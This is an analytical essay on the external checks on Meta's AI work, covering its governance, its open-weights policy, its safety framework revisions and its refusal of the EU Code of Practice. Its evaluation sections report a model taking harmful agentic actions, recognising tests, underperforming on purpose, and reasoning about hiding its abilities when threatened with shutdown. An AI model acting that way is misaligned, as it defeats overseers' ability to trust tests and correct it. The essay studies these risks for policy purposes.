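# External checks on Meta's superintelligence effort: regulation, lobbying and the Frontier AI Framework

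## Who controls Meta's AI work, and its turn away from open model weights

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since mid-2025 it has had a division to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company, runs it as chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so nobody inside Meta can easily overrule him on how to build the technology. Any limits on him come mostly from outside pressure by governments, courts, customers, rival companies and independent researchers. Four episodes give evidence of how strong that pressure is: Meta stopped publishing its best models, rewrote its own safety framework, refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and spent money and effort on AI politics in California and Washington.

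### Sixty-one percent of the votes

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document the company sends shareholders before their annual meeting. The roughly 342 million Class B shares carry 3.4 billion votes, compared with about 2.2 billion for all the Class A shares. That gives Zuckerberg 60.8% of the total, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined, although he holds only about 13% of the shares.

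At Meta's May 2026 shareholder meeting, a proposal to change the two-class share structure got 26.5% of the vote. The governance newsletter corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that, excluding Zuckerberg's shares, 85.2% of votes favored the change. By the same method, support for one director, John Elkann, falls from the official 82.7% to 44.6%. Meta lists eleven of its twelve directors as independent, and the board says the share structure lets directors and managers think about the long term. That may be true, but a director who opposes Zuckerberg still needs his votes to keep the seat.

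Meta's AI work sits mainly in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, traces the division to June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Meta had released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it was poorly received. After Wang joined, he and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rival labs, mostly to catch up, and reportedly offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

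Zuckerberg's goal, which he calls "personal superintelligence", is to give each person an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent would know what its owner cares about and work around the clock on their health, finances, relationships and hobbies. Zuckerberg also has his own definition of alignment, the field's word for getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He considers an agent aligned if it helps each user reach their own goals, within legal and safety limits, and doesn't impose Meta's values. Much of his case for light regulation depends on that definition.

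### What counts as a check

Plenty of things look like constraints on a company without constraining it much. Four questions help to tell them apart, and they apply to each of the episodes:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who judges whether Meta has complied?
3. What follows a breach?
4. Can Meta change the rule alone?

A speed limit does well on all four because the driver doesn't set it, doesn't decide whether the car was speeding, pays a fine for breaking it, and can't repeal it. A resolution to drive more carefully does badly on all four, though a conscientious driver may still keep it. A bad score therefore shows that good behavior depends on Meta continuing to want it, not that Meta behaves badly.

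### Zuckerberg's case that outside pressure is enough

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about values and it would have to rank some people's values above others'. He thinks safety should come from a balance of power in which many people, businesses and labs have capable AI and check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy or a market. He considers it a mistake to seek safety by perfecting one system.

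His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking. One attacker with superhuman skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, they would use it to repair their systems first. By this reasoning, the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

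The lawyer example works because a trial is a symmetrical contest with a judge. Biology is a harder case for the theory, since a second person with the same model does not cancel out the first person's pathogen. Zuckerberg recognizes that this is a different kind of problem and proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures. He also notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. His theory also depends on a major condition, which appears in his discussion of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve themselves. He grants that such a system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity and end up outweighing everyone else combined. His remedy is for labs and cloud companies to keep most of their computing power working for people, but no one is obliged to do so.

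Critics disputed Zuckerberg's premise. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that he had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that governments should facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. Platformer's objection seems at least partly right, because a balance of power among agents protects people only if each agent is under its owner's control, which is the point in dispute.

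Zuckerberg made a more practical argument in a post on X on September 15. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, had proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported the idea, according to the Associated Press report *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026). Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) gives a fuller text, which includes the line "Labs face significant liability if their models cause harm." As an example, he said Meta had held back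 Muse, the consumer agent it launched that month, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to do the same. He also said that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses outside evaluators in several areas, and called for more of them across the industry, according to *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* (Kanchwala).

Customers give labs a reason to make agents that serve them well, because people will drop an agent that books the wrong flight or leaks their messages. But this pressure does not protect anyone else. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network also wants an agent that follows instructions, and the hospital's patients have no say in the purchase. Nor can users easily spot a fault that appears once in a million conversations, or one that a model hides when it recognizes a test. Zuckerberg reasons that if billions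 of people use and scrutinize personal agents, then the labs will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Popularity is weak evidence for that, because billions of people use products whose inner workings they have never examined.

Liability is supposed to protect the people whom the market leaves out, but courts award damages after the injury. That's tolerable for a fraudulent purchase or a data leak, because money can put most of it right, but it doesn't help with an engineered epidemic. Meta itself drew this distinction in its first safety policy for advanced models. The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) limited its list of catastrophes to those whose effects are felt at once or that nobody could feasibly remedy. Damages awarded afterwards would do little to remedy these.

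The best reply is that liability has most of its effect before anyone sues. A carmaker tests its brakes because it could be sued if they fail. Meta made $83 billion in operating income in 2025, so it has a great deal to lose and could pay very large judgments. The Muse delay fits this account well, since Zuckerberg says Meta acted without an injury, court order or regulator prompting it. Meta also gave up something important by delaying, if he means what he wrote in August, when he called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable".

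This reply mostly succeeds for harms that a company can foresee, that victims can trace to it, and that cost less than the company is worth, but it fails for the largest harms. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so a disaster that costs ten times Meta's value frightens its shareholders no more than one that costs exactly that value. The two-month lead also supports the opposite conclusion, because if a lead is so valuable, Meta will find the next delay harder to accept, particularly when a rival is about to launch. The Muse delay does as badly on the four questions as the careful driver's resolution, because Meta set the standard, decided when Muse met it, faced no stated penalty for launching early, and can choose differently next time.

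Zuckerberg's own plan for biological risk has the timing problem, since it calls for a change of strategy after harm starts to appear. He wrote that labs should keep reducing the danger and adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". He also proposed an earlier step, in which labs would give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that its engineers could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before release. He wants this to delay releases as little as possible, so officials would learn about the models early, but labs would still make the launch decision.

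Zuckerberg has also announced a check inside Meta. In the August essay, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed, and said that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is more oversight than Meta had before, and he is right that the chief executives of other frontier labs also have wide authority over releases. Still, he casts 60.8% of the votes that elect the directors.

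### Open weights, closed weights and a partial return

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to a prompt. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Zuckerberg calls this open source, though Meta usually doesn't release everything used to make the model. For years, publishing weights was the most distinctive thing about Meta's AI, and it served as a kind of outside check because outsiders could examine the models without asking permission.

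In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that he believed "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future." He argued that it would spread the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make deployment safer. But he also said on a podcast at the time that a significant change in what the models could do might make it unsafe to open them. In February 2025 Meta wrote open release into the Frontier AI Framework, and in April it published the weights of Llama 4.

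In a letter on personal superintelligence that July, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but now said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, and a few selected partners could connect their own software to it in a private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

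Meta partly returned to open weights in August 2026. Alongside the essay, it published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* noted that users could download and alter the newly opened model but would not get everything used to make it. Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, here the proprietary Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta returned to openness because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and because openness would set the company apart and give it an argument for government support.

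Outsiders cannot determine whether Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights because the model was dangerous, but competition seems at least as good an explanation. The July letter and the old podcast caveat about a jump in capability suggest that danger was the reason. However, by Meta's own benchmark results, Muse Spark was roughly level with its rivals and did not pass them across the board. Four months later, Meta was ready to promise the weights of a later version, which better safeguards could partly explain.

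Meta's written policy changed along with its practice. In the 2025 framework, Meta said "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the framework's processes. It dropped that statement in April 2026, when it replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta now describes the benefit of sharing research papers, preparedness reports (its published accounts of a model's risks and safeguards) and, "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework, model weights". It previously presented outside assessment as a reason for opening advanced models, but now says that the broader community can inspect models "when open sourcing" them. The new framework presents closed and open release as two options among several.

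The first case answers all four questions. Meta wrote the policy on openness. Meta also decides which models to open, and its chief AI officer must approve deployment under the 2026 framework. Keeping Muse Spark closed probably wasn't a breach, because a company that states an intention may change its mind, and the framework set no penalty anyway. Meta then changed the wording on its own. Developers who had built on the Llama models could complain and keep using the copies they already had, but they had no right to the next model.

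Those surviving copies also make openness risky. When a model runs only on Meta's servers, Meta can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a fault or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, copies are on machines Meta doesn't control. Someone can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Meta can't recall the copies, whatever it later learns about the model. Zuckerberg replies that defenders get the same tools, and he cites companies that used open models to patch vulnerabilities during recent security incidents. That is a serious argument in cybersecurity, because a repair can spread as widely as an attack. It is much weaker for biological weapons, since the defence may be a vaccine that does not exist yet.

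In April 2026, outsiders lost the ability to test Meta's best model without Meta's permission. They could still type questions into the app, but they could not look inside the model, remove its safeguards to see how it behaved without them, or rerun Meta's tests on a copy that the company couldn't change. Llama 4 shows why independent testing matters. Meta later admitted that it had published benchmark scores from specialized, unreleased versions of that model, and the public version did worse. Anyone with enough hardware can check published scores against a released model if its weights are downloadable. For Muse Spark, outsiders depend much more on Meta's preparedness report and on the evaluators Meta lets in.

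By closing its strongest model, Meta reduced the risk of irreversible misuse, in which people nobody can identify use modified copies that Meta cannot recall. Closing the model also made the threat of liability somewhat more credible, because harm done through Meta's own servers is easier to trace to Meta than harm done with a modified download. The danger from Meta's internal use of the model did not change, but fewer outsiders could study the model.

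Muse Glimmer only partly restores the lost check. Researchers can examine it directly, but it is a smaller model that learned from Muse Spark and may not share the larger model's flaws. Opening a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would let outsiders study a model much closer to Muse Spark itself. But the plan to adjust once harmful examples emerge would not work for that model, because Meta could change its later models but not the copies people had already downloaded.

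## The Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 replacement

Before Meta releases a powerful model, openly or otherwise, its staff are supposed to check it against a safety policy that Meta wrote. The policy goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Meta and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks. Meta published its plan, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026.

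### How the first version worked

Meta's 2025 framework started with a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta then wrote threat scenarios describing how somebody might use a model to cause it. One outcome was an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, from start to finish. Meta listed an outcome only if it was plausible enough to simulate and "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

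Each scenario covered one essential part of the route to a disaster. Meta reasoned that if a model couldn't get an attacker through that part, the attacker couldn't use it to cause the disaster. Meta then rated the model's risk as moderate, high or critical. A moderate-risk model gave an attacker no significant help, and Meta could release it. A high-risk model helped significantly, but not enough for anyone to complete a whole scenario, so only a core research team could use it. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way Meta couldn't mitigate, so Meta was supposed to stop developing it.

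"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test. If a group could build a weapon in one month with Meta's model and in two with a rival's, Meta's model would have helped them a lot, but it would be hard to call that help unique. The test becomes harder to meet as the whole industry improves, because every lab can point to similar models from other labs. Such a model would probably still get the high rating, which required only significant help, but it would not trigger the rule about stopping development.

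That rule also had conditions. If a model seemed to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and look for other barriers between the attacker and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would write new threat scenarios around them and rate the model again. If the rating fell from critical to high, Meta could resume work on the model. Development would stay paused only if no barriers remained, and only until Meta identified adequate safeguards.

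This idea is sensible, because growing a pathogen is one step toward an epidemic, and a model that helps with that step may be useless for the rest. But the people looking for remaining barriers worked for the company that wanted to keep training the model. No numerical standard constrained them either, because Meta considered the science too immature for definitive measurements of how much a model helps an attacker. Senior decision-makers approved the final judgment.

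### What changed in April 2026

Meta dated version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 7, 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. It called the new document "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta also attached a change log, which makes the main differences easy to find:

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
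|---|---|---|
| Test for critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Measure for critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Test for high | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
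| Measure for high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who approves release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is mostly a change of label. Version 1.1 also required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and Meta could release a moderate-risk model. Under both versions, Meta adds safeguards to a dangerous model, reassesses it, and then releases it.

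The change at the critical level matters more, although it isn't purely a loosening. The condition for resuming work is now stricter. Meta previously needed only to have "identified" adequate safeguards, but now it must define, implement and validate them, and they must reduce the risk to moderate or lower. However, Meta no longer has to pause automatically while it investigates. Under the new table, development can proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. "Heightened access controls" replaced the rule that only a small number of experts could access a critical model.

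Meta tightened the trigger. It defines a model that substantially contributes to an outcome as "a material factor" in it, and a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor". Meta slightly overstates the change in its change log, because the old test for high risk never required uniqueness, and the uniqueness requirement remains in half of the new critical test. The other half is new. Under it, a model can be critical while it is still inside Meta, for instance because a thief could steal the weights or because the model might act on its own. Version 1.1 included little about that danger.

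The other substantial addition is loss of control, by which Meta means that people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain it. Meta focuses on two safeguards that would have to fail before many of the possible disasters could happen, testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves. A model might defeat the first safeguard by behaving well only during tests, or by speeding up AI research until new abilities appear faster than anyone can test them. This is a reasonable starting point, but the ratings leave out some well-known fears, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company or acquiring money and computing power for itself. Meta lists these as an emerging threat that needs more research.

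With version 2, Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release and a "model spec" describing how it wants its models to behave. It said it would regularly assess the risk from models it uses internally and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

### Two people decide

The 2025 framework left it unclear who was responsible for a release. Under Version 2, Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model before safeguards are applied. Either can then ask for more tests or safeguards, and a release needs Wang's approval. Wang also supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the safety work.

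Naming the decision-makers is an improvement, because outsiders now know whom to blame. But the decision rests with the executive Meta hired to lead its AI effort and with a subordinate. A director who wants to delay a launch has to persuade a boss who is under pressure to ship.

The framework has only one sentence on the board of directors, under which the board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance" but has no vote on a model and no stated right to see test results before launch. Zuckerberg's August promise that the board would approve release criteria would expand its role considerably. Outside experts can help assess threats and test models "where appropriate", and Meta usually decides when that is. Meta accepts that for certain catastrophic risks it will have to work with government officials, who know things its own staff don't.

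Employees can report breaches confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. The reports ultimately go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang, so Wang would receive a complaint that he had approved a model too early.

The framework sets no penalty for a breach, although California's SB 53 makes a published framework enforceable. Meta can also rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Wang and the director confirm each new version. Meta has promised to review the text at least once a year and publish its reasons for any change, so it would have to explain weakening a rule but could still do it.

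### Muse Spark's dangerous knowledge

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological threat scenario. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta treated the doubt as enough for a high rating, which is a cautious way to apply the rule.

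Meta then added safeguards. The model refuses dangerous requests, and other systems look for persistent misuse and for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. With those in place, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

Part of the evidence was BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to give information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Version 2 gives a refusal or safe answer at least 80% of the time as an example of an acceptable result. Muse Spark scored 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Meta tested its own model with full product safeguards and the others through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the safeguards in those companies' products.

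Muse Spark did well, but the standard is low. A model could answer one in five of these questions unsafely and still pass. Against a typical set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the safeguards), the example requires a safe response only 40% of the time. Meta says it may set a higher standard for more capable models, but the published minimum would not have delayed Muse Spark or a considerably worse model.

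The assessment also did not fully cover the third of the framework's three chemical and biological outcomes, the development of new kinds of biological weapon by highly skilled groups. Meta believed that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" there, but postponed the full assessment until a future deployment called for it. Meta reasoned that people could reach the model only through its own products, where the first two outcomes mattered most.

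### A ceiling that may not have applied

Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when working as an agent. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, and Version 2's illustrative ceiling is 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed with 51.4%.

The ceiling applies only once a model is capable enough to cause concern. Meta's examples are a model that can usually complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and one that can carry out a malicious task alongside the one its user requested without doing the requested task any worse. Muse Spark seems to have fallen short of both. It solved 42.9% of a set of coding problems that take people over an hour, and it did noticeably worse on its main task when it pursued a hidden goal.

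But version 2 contains another capability checkpoint, which Muse Spark appears to have met. It covers whether a model can do badly on chosen tests when told to, while performing normally on others. When Meta told Muse Spark to underperform on dangerous chemistry and biology questions, its scores fell by about 32 percentage points on those and by less than half a point on general knowledge. A model that meets a checkpoint moves on to harder tests, in which it must also avoid detection. A simple monitor caught Muse Spark more than 90% of the time, so Meta had grounds for keeping the loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower. It is unclear whether this checkpoint also activates the 50% ceiling, because Meta introduced its two examples with "such as" and so may not have listed every case.

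Muse Spark passed, scoring 2.3 points below the 50% ceiling. Meta published that ceiling on launch day, after testing versions of the model throughout its development. There is no evidence that anyone chose 50% to fit the result. Still, a ceiling set by an outside regulator would have been easier to trust, particularly since two of the three rivals in the comparison scored zero.

### When a model knows it is being tested

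All of these scores are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. The Decoder reported that the model often called test scenarios "alignment traps" and gave being under evaluation as its reason for being honest.

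Meta followed up and found that the awareness affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. The model also voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones, which suggests that it was suspicious partly because the test material was familiar.

In a second, less comforting set of experiments, Meta raised the stakes without telling the model to underperform. In the harshest version, Meta told Muse Spark that the company had terminated earlier models for showing too much expertise and would shut down any model that exceeded safe levels. The share of answers in which the model reasoned about hiding its abilities rose from 2.2% under mild pressure to 15.2% under the harshest. Its average score on the dangerous questions fell by about four points, with a statistically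 significant drop on two of the six question sets. Apollo found a larger effect, 32%, when it spelled out how the results would affect deployment, though it could not tell whether awareness of the test caused the underperformance.

This probably made no difference to the biology rating, because Meta had already assumed the worst case. But hidden skills could have changed the cybersecurity rating, which Meta set at moderate because Muse Spark scored poorly on hacking tests. There is no evidence that the model was hiding hacking skills, but Meta checked less carefully for them, running its main underperformance experiments only on chemistry and biology. Meta also acknowledged that tests of behavior cannot rule out that a model is clever enough to make its results as a whole look believable.

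The public probably had to wait about three weeks for these details. When Meta launched the model on April 8, it described the preparedness report as though it were part of that day's release. But The Decoder reported at the time that a full report was still to come, and the report is dated April 28. Version 2 requires publication "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is loose enough to allow such a delay. Outside researchers could find faults in Meta's reasoning, but only after people had started using the model.

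### Later models

By July, Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber rating before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The new model solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, up from 65.4% for the original. It still solved almost none of the more realistic attack scenarios in another test. Meta again added safeguards and lowered the rating to moderate or below. It also opened the model to outside developers, who could build their own agents with it.

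The model's rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1% in three months. Better training is the most likely explanation, but the model may also have become better at recognizing the test, since its score on a separate measure of situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1. Awareness alone can't explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on that measure and still took harmful actions 52.6% of the time.

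The safety process has sometimes delayed releases. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it withheld the strongest reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). In October it announced its most capable models so far in *Muse Wonder* (2026). It had trained them on long-running tasks and taught them to keep trying other approaches when blocked. Such models are much more likely to reach the two-hour checkpoint, so the 50% ceiling should matter more for them than it did for Muse Spark.

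Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had met the release thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This was the policy's third name in under two years, and version 2 may no longer be in force.

"Deploy with mitigations" is hardest to apply to an open release. Meta had rated both the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and had relied on refusals and on monitoring users' activity to lower the rating. Neither safeguard is dependable once people can download and retrain the model. Meta had left this kind of retraining out of its tests of the original Muse Spark because users couldn't access the weights, but version 2 of the framework requires Meta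 to consider it before an open release. Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and it put detailed results in a model card. It promised a full evaluation report "soon", but made the weights available to download that day.

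## The refusal to sign the European Code of Practice

Meta can rewrite its safety framework on its own, but not the European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in June 2024. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Muse models clearly qualify as general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

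### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to document how it built and tested the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. Meta's 2026 framework sets the equivalent threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. It also includes models with less training if they are likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous area. The European rules could therefore cover some models that Meta's framework does not.

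The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out that the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks without explaining how, which makes it hard for companies to be sure they have complied and for regulators to prove a violation. The Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign, was published on July 10, 2025, and was meant to fill that gap. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote it with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, officials and campaigners.

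The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives signatories a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories to the copyright chapter promise to take technical steps against infringing output, forbid infringing uses, and give rightsholders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter is by far the most demanding, and it applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

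### What a signatory promises on safety

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to first write a safety framework, as Meta already does. The framework sorts risks into tiers, explains which risks the company will accept, and describes the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

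The Code requires a company to make a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The company identifies and analyzes the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Four kinds of risk need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta's 2026 framework covers most of this list but treats radiological and nuclear risks as emerging ones. Harmful manipulation is not one of its three risk areas, which is a conspicuous omission given that Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.

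Signatories also run lighter tests during development and keep monitoring a model after release. They may have to bring in outside evaluators if a model is riskier than those already on the EU market, and they must submit an initial report on a serious incident within days. They send an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. They also send the office reports on what they have done to apply the framework.

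### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18, 2025, that Meta would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't name the measures, but the Code's text gives some support to both complaints.

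Signatories face real legal uncertainty. They make a long list of promises without any guarantee in return, because the Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The European Union confirmed this in a 2026 amendment, whose preamble says codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. What the promises require can also change. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", which will mean something different next year, and signatories accept that the Code's purpose will guide its interpretation. A company could therefore follow the text exactly and still lose a dispute over its purpose. The Center for AI Safety overstated the Code's legal protection when it wrote that regulators would assume a company complying with the Code also complied with the Act.

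Kaplan's first objection is a fair criticism of the Code but a poor reason for refusing to sign it, because staying out doesn't make the law any clearer. Meta must still comply with the Act, whose wording is vaguer than the Code's, and has to work out for itself what evidence will satisfy the AI Office. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which is much easier to judge than whether a company has adequately reduced systemic risk.

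Meta's second objection, that the Code goes beyond the Act, is stronger. The Code asks companies to forecast when they will reach a new tier of risk and to describe how governments influence their decisions, but Article 55 mentions neither. The Code's duty to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, is based partly on the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Meta still can't safely ignore the parts it considers excessive. The think tank interface argued that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, so it may end up defining what the law requires even of companies that reject it.

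Still, Meta had ways to limit its exposure. Signatories may use other methods if they can show that the results are at least as safe, and they can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They can also sign single chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission (2025). If Meta objected to the safety chapter, it could have signed only the transparency and copyright chapters, but it didn't sign any.

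### The European companies that wanted a delay

Kaplan also said Meta shared European businesses' concern that over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", as quoted by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Several European AI companies, including the French developer Mistral, had indeed asked the EU to postpone the Act by two years, and the Commission had declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

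However, wanting more time to comply with a law is different from rejecting the guide to complying with it. Mistral signed the Code, and so did Germany's Aleph Alpha, along with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all among the 26 early signatories that Kroet (2025) reported. Anthropic signed too. Among the American companies competing to build the most capable models, only Meta refused entirely. The US administration took a view similar to Meta's, however, and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

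The prediction that the Code would throttle developers hasn't held up well for the largest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and Meta spent the following year trying to catch up with them. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Smaller European companies may have found the rules more of a burden because they have fewer lawyers and evaluators, but the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with models above the systemic-risk threshold.

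### What refusal changes

Refusing to sign did not change Meta's legal duties, which began on August 2, 2025, for models released from that date. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply, which gives Meta extra time for its older Llama models but not for Muse.

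A company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to hand over information properly, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or 7% of that year's operating income.

Meta gave up easier treatment by refusing to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Kroet reported that non-signatories would face more inspections. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they discuss how to apply the Code.

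The refusal also left the AI Office without a commitment from Meta to send its unredacted framework and risk reports unprompted, as signatories must. The office may have to request comparable material, which requires knowing what to ask for. This is probably the refusal's most important effect on safety, because officials can still fine Meta for breaking the Act but may find out about a problem later.

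### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give businesses more time. Rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, according to the National Law Review.

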